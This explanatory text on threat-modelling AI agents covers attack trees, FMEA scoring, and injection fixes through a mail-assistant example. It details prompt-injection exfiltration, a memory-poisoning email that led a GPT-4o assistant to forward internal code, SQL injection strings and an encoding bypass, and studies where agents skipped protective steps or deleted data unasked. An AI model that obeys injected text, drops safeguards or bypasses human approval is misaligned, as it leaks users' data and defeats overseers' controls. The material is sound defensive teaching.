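Working back from the outcome makes this easier to find, because the team has to think of every way for text to leave, including ways nobody has drawn. A team that copies its exits from the diagram will find only sent mail. Taking away the agent's power to send mail would eliminate both minimal cut sets in that team's tree, but two more that the tree omits would remain. Forgetting an alternative under an OR gate makes a system look safer than it is. This is a much worse mistake than forgetting a condition under an AND gate, which makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

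Schneier recommends having someone else add to the tree, and repeating this for months if necessary, but concedes that there is always a chance of missing an attack. Ready-made trees are of limited help in finding attacks that combine several steps. Those that Shostack published for STRIDE consist almost entirely of OR gates, where any one step is enough by itself. They also stop at the immediate threat. For example, someone who takes over a server can then tamper with its files, but Shostack left out such follow-on steps to avoid "a maze of twisty little trees, all alike". The team has to work out for itself how an attack in one tree leads to another.

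### Passing values up the tree

Counting minimal cut sets treats them all alike, although some are much easier to carry out. Suppose an outsider needs one hour to get text in by mail and three to get it in by shared document. Finding wording that the agent will follow takes ten hours. The agent's access to the document costs the outsider nothing, and an exit takes one hour by sent mail or two by image. These figures are invented, but the method is Schneier's:

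min(1, 3) + 10 + 0 + min(1, 2) = 12 hours

A perfect mail filter removes the one-hour entrance and, with it, half of the minimal cut sets. But it adds only two hours to the attacker's work, for a total of 14, which is the same problem the safe owner had.

Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this kind of calculation is sound. Write ▽ for what an OR gate does to its values and △ for what an AND gate does. Neither the order nor the grouping of the values may matter, and the two operations must satisfy

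*x* △ (*y* ▽ *z*) = (*x* △ *y*) ▽ (*x* △ *z*)

The condition holds for costs, where ▽ takes the minimum and △ adds. For example, 10 + min(1, 3) and min(10 + 1, 10 + 3) both equal 11. It also holds for the skill an attack requires, where an OR gate takes the easiest alternative and an AND gate takes the hardest step.

The condition fails for a quantity a team would want to calculate, the work needed to defend against every attack. An AND gate takes the minimum, because blocking one step is enough to stop an attack, and an OR gate adds, because every attack has to be stopped. Suppose removing document access takes five days of work and preventing any other event in the mail assistant's tree takes ten. Working up the tree gives min(10 + 10, 10, 5, 10 + 10) = 5 days. Working from the flat list gives five days for each of the four attacks, or 20 in all. The correct answer is five, because the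 list counts the same change four times. A team that estimates the work attack by attack will therefore overestimate it for any repair that several attacks share.

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that an OR gate gives the total probability in a fault tree, but the probability of the most promising attack in an attack tree. Suppose hostile text has a 10% chance of working by mail and the same chance by shared document. The fault tree gives 19% if the attempts are independent, while the attack tree gives 10%. The lower figure suits an attacker who gets one try. But an outsider can easily try both routes, and the attempts are unlikely to be independent because the same agent reads the text either way, so the chance is probably somewhere between the two figures.

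Analysts may also want to weigh an attack's cost against the damage it does. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) looks for the Pareto front, the set of attacks for which no other attack is better on one measure without being worse on the other. In its factory example, one attack does 200 units of damage at a cost of 1, so it is preferable to another that does 10 at a cost of 2. Even the simplest of these problems are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large tree. This matters for tools that generate trees automatically from a whole company network, though hardly for a tree with six events.

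### The risk priority number

Trees show how failures combine, but a team with several dozen findings also needs to put them in order. The traditional FMEA answer is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the team works on the highest products first. A high detectability score is bad: it means that people are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. Here are two accidents that the mail assistant might have, with invented scores:

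| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a private contract to the wrong person | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Summary leaves out a newsletter | 3 | 10 | 2 | 60 |

Two failure modes can have the same risk priority number (RPN) even when few companies would consider them equally urgent. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", mainly because its scores are ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure the differences between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying by it has no clear meaning.

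The misdirected contract scores 60, so it ranks below a failure whose scores of 4, 8 and 2 multiply to 64. If the team relabels the worst severity as 12 instead of 10, the contract scores 72 and ranks first, even though the severities are still in the same order and the team has learned nothing new about either failure.

Bowles's other objections, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain them, concern the products themselves:

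- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, for example, and the value below 1,000 is 900. A gap of 100 at the top of the scale may therefore mean no more than a gap of 1 at the bottom.
- Different failures often get the same number. There are 24 ways to score 60, and as many to score 72 or 120.
- A one-point change has uneven effects. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point takes the product to 256 in one case and 216 in the other.
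- Comparing two products properly requires some idea of what a point on one scale is worth on another, and the formula doesn't supply one.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) compares several replacements. One, included in the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, adds the three scores. This makes sense if each scale is logarithmic, with each extra point meaning, for example, ten times as many failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The sums run from 3 to 30 without gaps, but up to 75 combinations of scores give the same total. Another replacement raises 3 to the power of each score and adds the results. It produces 220 distinct values, but their range is so wide that they are hard to interpret.

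Neither replacement separates the misdirected contract from the missing newsletter. Both failures have scores of 2, 3 and 10, in a different order, so any formula that treats the three scales alike gives them the same result. Ciani and colleagues conclude that every alternative introduces its own problems and that the traditional product is still suitable in many cases. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, still multiplies the scores but treats the result as a rough stand-in for risk, useful for comparing one workflow with another. This use is reasonable as long as nobody later sets a cut-off and ignores everything below it.

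### Action priority tables

The car industry, which did much to spread the RPN, has replaced it with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). The tables appear in a joint FMEA handbook that the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published in June 2019. The team looks up its three scores in the tables to find whether the priority is High, Medium or Low. The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detectability.

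According to Barsalou, for a High grade the team must improve the design or its controls, or write down a strong reason why the existing controls are enough. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, it may leave things as they are. The grade indicates how soon to act rather than how large the risk is.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
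| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 60 | High |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 60 | Low |

The tables clearly do better on the pair at 120, which is Barsalou's own example. One of those failures threatens someone's life, while customers would barely notice the other. But the misdirected contract and the missing newsletter still get the same rating, Low. The tables allow a team to leave even the most severe failures alone if they are rare and easy to catch.

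Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of scores to see how much work each approach would create. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more meant acting on 5,141 of them, while acting only on High meant 3,199. Acting on both High and Medium covered about as many as the RPN rule. The scores were random, and real failures won't be spread so evenly, so the reduction in work could be quite different in practice. The two approaches also often disagreed in the simulation, where 249 of the High cases had an RPN below 100.

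A table avoids multiplying ordinal scores, but a one-point difference can still change the result sharply. With severity 10 and detectability 3, an occurrence score of 3 gives Low and a score of 4 gives High. People disagree by far more than one point. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), members of a British radiotherapy team scored 34 failure modes, and for half of these their scores were more than five points apart on at least one scale.

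### Scoring an attacker

All of these scores assume that failures happen at some rate. Suppose a team scores the contract leak before anyone has heard of prompt injection. The team gives the leak an occurrence score of 2 because nobody has seen the agent forward a contract unasked. With severity 10 and detectability 3, the RPN is 60 and the action priority is Low. Then an outsider learns how to cause the leak with an email. Occurrence goes to 10, the RPN rises to 300 and the priority becomes High, although the agent hasn't changed. If the email also tells the agent not to mention the forwarding in its summary, detectability might go to 9 and the RPN to 900.

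An attacker also makes the rows depend on each other. Filtering hostile mail gives attackers a reason to share documents instead, whereas replacing a worn valve doesn't make the limit switch fail more often. The occurrence score for shared documents should rise after the mail filter is added, even though that part of the system hasn't changed. Giving every possible attack a 10 would be safe but useless for ranking, so security teams try to replace the occurrence score with something more informative.

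One substitute is the attacker's capability. Schneier suggests describing the likely attackers by their money, skill, access and tolerance for risk, and keeping only the branches within their reach. Bored graduate students who study a system probably won't bribe anyone, but organised criminals may. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, the European car-security project EVITA used attack trees in a similar way to estimate the "attack potential" of each scenario, which is roughly how much an attacker needs to carry it out.

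*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) combines this with ordinary failures by giving each component failure a probability and each attack step a cost. An attacker can then spend more for a better chance of success. The analysis distinguishes an attacker with a fixed budget for one attempt from one who attacks many similar systems and wants a low average cost. The difference is large for the mail assistant. If finding the right wording takes ten hours, that may be enough to protect a single user of little interest. Spread over ten thousand mailboxes, it comes to 3.6 seconds each, and once somebody publishes the wording, later attackers can skip that work. Schneier warns that the values in a tree change as attacks become easier, so an estimate of capability needs a date and someone to revise it.

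Exploitability scores rate the flaw itself, so the team doesn't have to guess who the attacker is. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It combines how much harm a flaw can do with how easy it is to exploit, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, needs an account, or needs a user to do something. The contract leak looks bad on all of these, since the outsider needs only an email address and the user only has to ask for a summary. But a flaw can be easy to exploit without anyone wanting to exploit it, and when many flaws have similarly high scores, the scores do little to help the team decide which to fix first.

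Evidence of exploitation comes closest to a real occurrence rate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. Both help a company decide which of its thousand outstanding software updates to install first. They are much less useful to the team designing the mail assistant, because they cover published flaws in existing products. Evidence also becomes available only after someone has noticed an attack. Shostack wrote in 2014 that nobody could arrange the published trees by likelihood, partly because the security community knew relatively little about which threats occur in practice.

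A design team therefore has to rely more on what it can judge for itself. It knows which documents would do serious damage if they leaked, and it can count the minimal cut sets that would remain after each repair, without having to estimate how often anyone will attack. For the mail assistant, blocking remote images might take an afternoon and would remove two of the four cut sets, however the hostile text is worded. So it ranks ahead of improving the mail filter, even though email is the more obvious way in.

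## Closing a path: repairing one flaw or removing its whole class

An instance fix, such as a mail filter rule against one particular hostile message, stops one known failure. Blocking remote images is a class fix because it makes a whole kind of failure impossible.

Most repairs to software that takes untrusted input do one of four things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Reject input that the team knows to be bad, using a denylist.
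2. Accept only input that the team knows to be good, using an allowlist.
3. Keep instructions and data in separate channels, so that nothing in the data can act as an instruction.
4. Take away the privilege that makes the failure harmful.

The order has exceptions, but it holds up fairly well for SQL injection, a flaw old enough that developers have tried all four.

### One query and four repairs

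SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to most databases. Suppose the mail assistant's company keeps all its employees' mail in one database and gives each employee a number. To find what Ana has sent to employee 7, the tool runner pastes her name into a query:

```
SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = 7 AND sender = 'Ana'
```

When a message arrives, the agent looks up earlier mail from the same sender. Outsiders choose their own display names, and one of them picks `' OR 'a'='a`. The query becomes:

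```
SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = 7 AND sender = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the display name ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, so the search returns the subject line of every message in the company.

A team with a denylist might reject any name that contains `'a'='a`, but the outsider can use `'b'='b` instead. If the team rejects the equals sign, the outsider can write `' OR 'a' LIKE 'a`, which has the same effect. Rejecting the letters "or" would block users named Victor and Nora, and rejecting quotation marks would block O'Brien. Each rule covers an attack that somebody has already thought of. The firewall designer Marcus Ranum dismissed this approach as "enumerating badness".

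Escaping lets O'Brien back in. The program puts a backslash before every quotation mark, which tells databases such as MySQL that the mark belongs to the name. This works only if the program and the database agree on what counts as a character. Software stores text as numbers, which programmers write in hexadecimal. The quotation mark is 27 and the backslash is 5C. GBK, an encoding for Chinese, stores many characters as pairs of numbers, and BF 5C is one such pair. An escaping routine that knows nothing about GBK can be fooled like this:

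| Step | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Outsider sends a stray BF and a quotation mark | BF 27 |
| Routine finds the quotation mark and puts a backslash before it | BF 5C 27 |
| Database reads one Chinese character, then a quotation mark | (BF 5C) (27) |

The backslash has become half of a Chinese character, so the quotation mark still ends the name. The team can make the routine handle GBK, but the problem returns with any other encoding that the routine and the database interpret differently. Escaping also does nothing where a number belongs in the query, because an input such as `7 OR 1=1` contains no quotation mark to escape.

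How well an allowlist works depends on the field. The program can accept only digits for the employee number, and nobody can write a SQL instruction in digits alone. A name field has to accept letters, spaces and apostrophes, because a stricter list would reject some people's real names, but those characters are enough to write the injection `' OR 'a' LIKE 'a`.

A parameterised query puts the instruction and the data in separate channels:

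```
SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?
```

The program sends this text to the database and supplies the number and the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query from the text alone, so nothing in a value can change that structure. A search for O'Brien still finds O'Brien's mail, and a search for `' OR 'a'='a` looks for a sender with that name. The protection depends on the library, because some libraries imitate placeholders by escaping the values and pasting them into the text, which brings back the encoding problem.

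A placeholder can stand only for a value. The database can't plan a search without the table's name, so it rejects `FROM ?` as an error. If users can choose between a `mail` table and an `archive` table, the program has to put the table's name directly into the query text. An allowlist is the right repair here because there are only two acceptable names and the developers know both. The program checks the user's choice against the list and then uses its own copy of the name. Sort columns need the same treatment.

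The last repair is to give the tool runner a database account that can read only employee 7's mail. The injection may still work, but it returns only mail that employee 7 could already see. This also protects against other mistakes, such as a developer forgetting the condition on `owner`. However, it requires more administration, and a feature that searches a shared mailbox would need its own permission.

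*Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, by Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), generalises the use of separate channels, advising designers to avoid interfaces that take data and instructions in a single string. Where such an interface is unavoidable, as with SQL, it suggests wrapping it in another that keeps the two apart. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so the security of the mail assistant's agent depends much more on its privileges.

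### Making the safe way the only way

A developer who understands parameterised queries can still paste a user-supplied name into one query out of several hundred. Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, describes how Google ruled this out. Its database interface accepts only a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, instead of ordinary strings, and developers can build that type only from text written in the program's own source code. A query with a pasted-in name does not compile, so the mistake never reaches users. Developers can still write a query that chooses between two table names, provided both names appear in the source code.

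A determined programmer could get around this by looking up each character of an outsider's text in a table of approved single characters and joining the results. Kern concedes this but says it has not been a significant problem, because such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The design protects well-meaning developers from accidents, so a company that runs code from strangers would need something else. In more than a decade, nobody has reported a SQL injection flaw in the hundreds of Google applications that use these interfaces.

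Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a similar flaw in web pages. If a site inserts a photo album's title into a page without escaping it, someone can put a script in the title. The script then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the album and can act on their account. Kern told OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, that escaping had failed here too because a large web application has to do it hundreds of times, and it is extremely difficult to remember every place and apply the right rule in each.

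Google's *Secure by Design* describes the replacement. Developers build pages through a template system that handles each piece of data correctly for its position in the page, and automatic checks block code that bypasses the system. For a script hidden in an album title to run, an attacker would have to get around the check on how the program builds its responses, find a flaw in the template system, and defeat a browser rule about which scripts may run. Over three years, hundreds of applications built this way had fewer than one XSS report a year in total.

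Google pays outsiders to report flaws, and it raised the rewards while the number of reports across its web services was falling, so a lack of interest is an unlikely explanation for the decline. Some flaws may still have gone unnoticed and therefore unreported.

### Memory safety in Android

The largest fix for a whole class of flaws, among those with published figures, concerns memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use, for example by reading the eleventh entry in a list of ten. Attackers can use such errors to take over the program. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of them, partly by checking that an entry exists before using it. Around 2019, the Android team began to favour these languages for new code.

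| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | under 20% |

The figures for 2019 and 2024 come from Google (2024), the one for 2022 from Fudzilla, and the latest from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024. Combined with the shares, these counts imply that all other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114 as the code base grew. The new languages removed most of one class but did not remove the others. In December 2026, Google fixed 85 flaws in one Android release, two of which could have let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner (The Hacker News, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That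 Could Allow RCE*, 2026).

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, which makes the drop surprising. Google attributes it to the age of that code. People find and fix flaws over time, so old code has fewer left. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the fraction remaining after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the fraction left after five years is e^(−2), or about 14%. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which put the ratio at 3.4. Either way, a team that stops adding unsafe code can leave most of the old code in place while its flaws dwindle. However, these lifetimes come only from flaws that somebody eventually found, and nobody knows how long the others last.

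Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines for Android's Rust code, against roughly 1,000 per million for its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, so the exact ratio is imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Switching to Rust doesn't seem to have slowed the developers down. They undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code.

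### Patched flaws that return

Repairing one flaw at a time has a worse record than removing the whole class. For the first half of 2022, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, counted 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that the software's makers had already patched. For the whole year, 17 of 41 were variants of flaws that somebody had already reported, a slightly wider category.

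One Windows patch blocked the route the known attack used but left the underlying error, and attackers came back by another route. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code, and attackers were exploiting it by early 2022.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Google's results for XSS or SQL injection, because Project Zero counts flaws that attackers were caught using in many companies' products, while the other figures count reports about Google's own software. Still, attackers can learn from a patch for a single flaw where to look for the next one.

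### Checking that the path is closed

The simplest check is a regression test, which repeats the original attack whenever the code changes. It works well against an old flaw that returns unchanged, as happened in WebKit, but much less well against variants. If the team rejects the equals sign, a test with `' OR 'a'='a` passes, but the version with `LIKE` still returns the whole company's mail. More tests help, but they never cover every input. Google's *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021) concludes from decades of experience that testing and code inspection cannot ensure that a complex web application is free of XSS.

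To search for variants, reviewers describe the mistake, rather than the attack, in general terms and look for it elsewhere, as happened under Weissman's method when a single coding error turned up in a library macro. For the mail query, that means finding every place where the code joins text to a query. This search can miss dangerous calls elsewhere in the code. Kern gives the example of a function that adds a search condition from its caller to a query. The joining happens only inside the function, but any call that passes it text from outside is dangerous, and those calls look harmless.

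Static analysis of data flows tries to follow such connections automatically, without running the program. A tool traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, and whether anything checks it on the way. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents such a tool for agents. On the paper's own set of 42 known flaws, the tool found 40 and raised six false alarms, while two general-purpose tools found 10 and 11. The comparison somewhat favors the new tool, because more than half of the flaws were exposed passwords and keys or faulty configuration files, which the general-purpose tools mostly weren't designed to look for.

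Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't follow data from one function into another, so it could miss Kern's example. It also can't confirm that a check works. The tool gives a suspicious flow inside a function that the agent can call an initial confidence of 0.90, then multiplies this by 0.20 if it finds something that looks like a safeguard. The result, 0.18, is below the threshold of 0.30, so the tool hides the finding from the developer. One of the safeguards it recognises is a type check, but checking that a display name is text wouldn't stop `' OR 'a'='a`, because that is text too.

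*Beyond Predefined Sinks*, by Cui (2026), illustrates how much such tools leave undecided. It analyses 67 real agent projects and finds 23,866 places where the code does something sensitive, such as running a command or writing a file. The paper's tool found evidence of a path from an input to the operation in 41% of them, and a possible safeguard in 13%. The remaining operations may be harmless, or the path may run through code that the tool can't follow. Cui adds that a visible safeguard may be incomplete or ineffective.

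In an agent, the tool can trace a message from the mailbox to the language model and a call from the model to the tool runner, but it can't determine which messages will lead to which calls. If it treats everything the model writes as untrusted, it will flag the calls that the assistant needs in order to work.

Class fixes are easier to check. With `TrustedSqlString`, the compiler checks every query each time someone builds the program, and people need to review only the small module that creates the trusted strings. This can also miss flaws. In Java, for example, a feature called reflection lets code change another module's private values.

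### When the control itself fails

Every control is a new part of the system and needs its own rows in the FMEA table. For example, if a program doesn't check that a list entry exists, an attacker may be able to take it over by asking for the eleventh entry in a list of ten. Adding the check may make the program stop instead. That is much better, but an attacker who can stop a server at will can use this for a denial-of-service attack.

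Android's one Rust flaw, in an image library, could have let data spill into neighbouring memory. Android's memory allocator places guard pages, areas that no program may touch, around large blocks, so the spill caused a crash and nobody could exploit it. But the crash reports did not make clear that a spill was the cause, which slowed the response. The allocator is also optional, so some manufacturers' phones may lack it.

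The most important question about a control is what happens when it stops working. A control fails open if the action it was guarding goes ahead without it, and fails closed if the action stops. The mail assistant might have these three:

| Control that stops working | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Agent reads unfiltered mail | Agent reads no new mail |
| Check on recipients | Agent can send mail to anyone | Agent can send no mail |
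| Block on remote images | Pictures load, with any private text in their addresses | Answers appear without pictures |

Failing closed has almost no downside for the image block, so there is little reason to choose anything else. The choice is harder for the mail filter, because an outsider might crash a filter that fails open to get a hostile message through, or crash one that fails closed to make the user miss an urgent message. The team has to decide which effect is worse, and could reasonably compromise by letting the user read the unfiltered mail while keeping it from the agent.

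In ordinary software, the designers make this choice and the program follows it. An agent can undo that choice, because when one step fails, it looks for another way to finish the task.

### Agents that carried on without protection

In *The Detour Is the Danger* (November 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested how often this happens. They gave seven language models 12 kinds of task, each with a protective step that had to come before a risky one. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database. Nothing enforced this order except the task's instructions.

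The researchers then made some of the services fail briefly. The imagined attacker sends no text to the agent. For example, they might control another program that shares the scanner's quota and use up the quota, so that the scanner rejects the agent's requests. Unlike prompt injection, this attack involves no hostile text for a filter to detect.

The 756 runs were divided equally among no faults, random faults and faults aimed at the protective step. A few did not finish normally, so the totals below are slightly lower.

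| Condition | Risky step went ahead unprotected | Agent dropped the protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84 of 251 (33%) | – |
| Random fault | 37% | 9 of 247 (4%) |
| Fault aimed at the protective step | 49% | 41 of 249 (16%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs where the agent dropped the protection after a fault, it still completed the task, so someone who looked only at the result would have seen a successful upload. The gap between random and targeted faults is partly due to how often each kind hit the protective step.

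The figure for runs without faults is arguably more worrying. The protection was missing in a third of them although every service worked, so written instructions were a weak control to begin with. The models also differed widely. When the fault hit the protective step, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped it after a fault, but only because it worked unprotected from the start in 25 of 36 runs. None of the seven models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those.

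Clearer error messages made little difference in a second experiment by Ma and colleagues, which covered 1,296 runs and four models. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the failed service reported an outright failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown one. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected steps even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was not in place.

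A gate outside the model did work. Whatever route the agent takes, the gate refuses the upload, edit or query unless there is evidence that the protection is in place for that file or database. In a third experiment, with 864 runs, protection was lost 97 times in the runs without the gate and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Ma and colleagues note that a correctly built gate should produce exactly this result, and that the result doesn't prove such a gate would cover everything in a real product.

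Failing closed could keep models from finishing their tasks. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that simply refused, but 21 of 33 with a gate that also explained which safe alternatives remained. DeepSeek Flash finished 28 of 36 with the first gate and all 35 with the second. A team that wants people to keep a control switched on has good reason to build a gate that explains the alternatives.

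The gate also had a failure mode, because the original version treated an approval as valid for the whole session. The researchers scripted 112 operations in which the approval had since expired, changed or been withdrawn, or the service that confirms approvals was unavailable. The gate allowed all 112. A revised version, which checks the approval again immediately before each operation, rejected them all.

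## What the method has found in AI agents

Ma and colleagues looked for a single failure mode in agents, the skipped safeguard. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tried to list agents' failure modes in general and published the list in April 2025 as *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, who wrote it, describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis. A second version followed in June 2026, after a year of attacks on agents in use, and gives some idea of how good the first was.

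### How Microsoft made its list

The team had made such lists before, starting in 2019 with one for older kinds of AI system. Microsoft says the team began its list for agents with failures it had found by attacking the company's own products. The team also reviewed code and threat models, interviewed outside developers building agents, and asked groups across the company, from research to security response, to check and refine the list. Some of the agents it considered did not exist yet, so it talked to the researchers designing them.

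An FMEA normally examines the parts of one system. Agents vary too much in design for that, so Bryan and colleagues looked at what agents can do instead. An agent may be able to make its own decisions, observe its surroundings, change them, remember things, and work with other agents. The mail assistant can do the first three.

The team classified each failure as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agent, while a safety failure harms users or society, for example by giving one group of users worse service. A failure is novel if it can occur only in agents, and existing if it also occurs in other AI systems but is more likely or more harmful in agents. The table lists all 27 failures, some in simpler wording.

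| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Agent compromise; agent impersonation; adding a hostile agent; diverting or cutting short the agents' workflow; tampering with the set-up of new agents; building a jailbreak (text that makes a model break its rules) across several agents | Harmful content in messages between agents; unfair allocation among users; loss of organizational knowledge; putting the goal before users' safety |
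| **Existing** | Memory poisoning and theft; knowledge base poisoning; cross-domain prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised or malicious functions; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance | Insufficient transparency and accountability; parasocial relationships; bias amplification; user impersonation; requests for consent that users can't understand; hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions |

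The contract leak is an example of cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for prompt injection through outside content. Many of the other failures can happen without an attacker. In one of the white paper's scenarios, an agent that has to keep adding records to a nearly full database deletes the old records to make room. In another, a user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table.

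The list is incomplete as an FMEA. It has no scores for severity, occurrence or detectability. Bryan and colleagues define eight effects, such as denial of service and loss of users' trust, but give the same six for every novel security failure, so a team can't use the effects to decide which of those failures to fix first. Some entries, such as incorrect permissions and insufficient isolation, are causes rather than failure modes. The Reliability Analysis Center's handbook had the same problem with software. In practice the list works more like STRIDE, as a set of prompts for a team that already has a diagram of its own system. Microsoft recommends using it alongside ordinary threat modelling.

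Bryan and colleagues also left out failures that an agent inherits from its language model, unless being an agent adds something new to them. They warn that the list is not exhaustive.

### A mail assistant with a memory

To demonstrate one entry, the team built a mail assistant similar to the running example and gave it a memory. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and decided for itself what to store and when to look it up. It could reply to each incoming message, ignore it, or notify the user.

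The attack was a single email, sent before all the others. It asked the assistant to remember a new procedure, which was to forward anything about the company's internal code to an outside address. The assistant then received 30 harmless test emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a reply were all about internal code.

The assistant forwarded four of those ten. The other six attempts failed only because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. The team then changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to tell the assistant to check its memory before every reply, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. A developer might easily make the same change to get better answers.

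The cause of the increase is clear enough, but a test with ten emails, one model and one malicious instruction is too small to show how other assistants would behave. The attack would be hard to notice because the assistant kept handling unrelated mail correctly.

Adding a memory to the mail assistant's diagram adds a data store and a flow in each direction, which together add nine cells to the STRIDE grid. Tampering with the memory, the most obvious cell, fits as badly as tampering with the mailbox did, because the assistant writes the entry itself and has permission to do so. The stored instruction also remains even if the user deletes the hostile email or the company installs a perfect mail filter the next day. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside confirmation before the assistant stores anything and checking memories before it acts on them, but they tested neither remedy.

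### The list after a year of attacks

According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, twelve months of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of the first list's predictions, disproved others, and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. The announcement doesn't name the disproved predictions, which makes it hard for other teams to learn from them.

Bryan and colleagues had called cross-domain prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and it remained the testers' most reliable way in. Memory poisoning was also common, often as the next step after an injection. The failure that testers exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, in which an agent carries out an action that someone should have reviewed first. In several engagements, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result such as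 stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent. A team that writes "ask the user first" in the remedy column therefore needs to analyse how the approval step itself can fail.

All three of these failures were in the "existing" half of the 2025 list. Microsoft reports no frequency for any of the six novel security failures. This suggests that a team with little time should start with the older problems. It doesn't prove that the novel failures are rare, because testers choose what to attack and Microsoft gives frequencies only in words such as "high".

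The second version adds seven categories. One of them concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools.

| Added in 2026 | What happens | Nearest entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plug-in, prompt template or tool description from another supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code | Malicious functions |
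| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's final goal, while the rest of the agent works normally | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack | An agent that operates a computer through its screen follows instructions hidden in what the screen shows | Cross-domain prompt injection |
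| Session context contamination | Text planted early in a long session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious by itself | Memory poisoning |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the protocol; for example, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones | Malicious functions |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan the next step | None |

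The first list could have included goal hijacking, which needed no new technology. The 2025 white paper mentions attacks that manipulate an agent's intent, but treats this as an effect, under "agent misalignment". Trust escalation could have been included too. The white paper describes an impostor taking the name of an agent called "security_agent", and Microsoft compares the new category to the decades-old confused deputy problem. Long sessions also existed in 2025, and Bryan and colleagues had considered attacks that emerge only over several exchanges between agents.

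Capability disclosure is the most instructive omission. Researchers had described ways to extract a model's hidden instructions by 2022. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, and Bryan and colleagues had decided to exclude failures inherited from the model, which may be why they didn't list it. The testers then found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on learning such details first. The omission resembles those in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study, where a threat was left off the list because of an assumption about what mattered.

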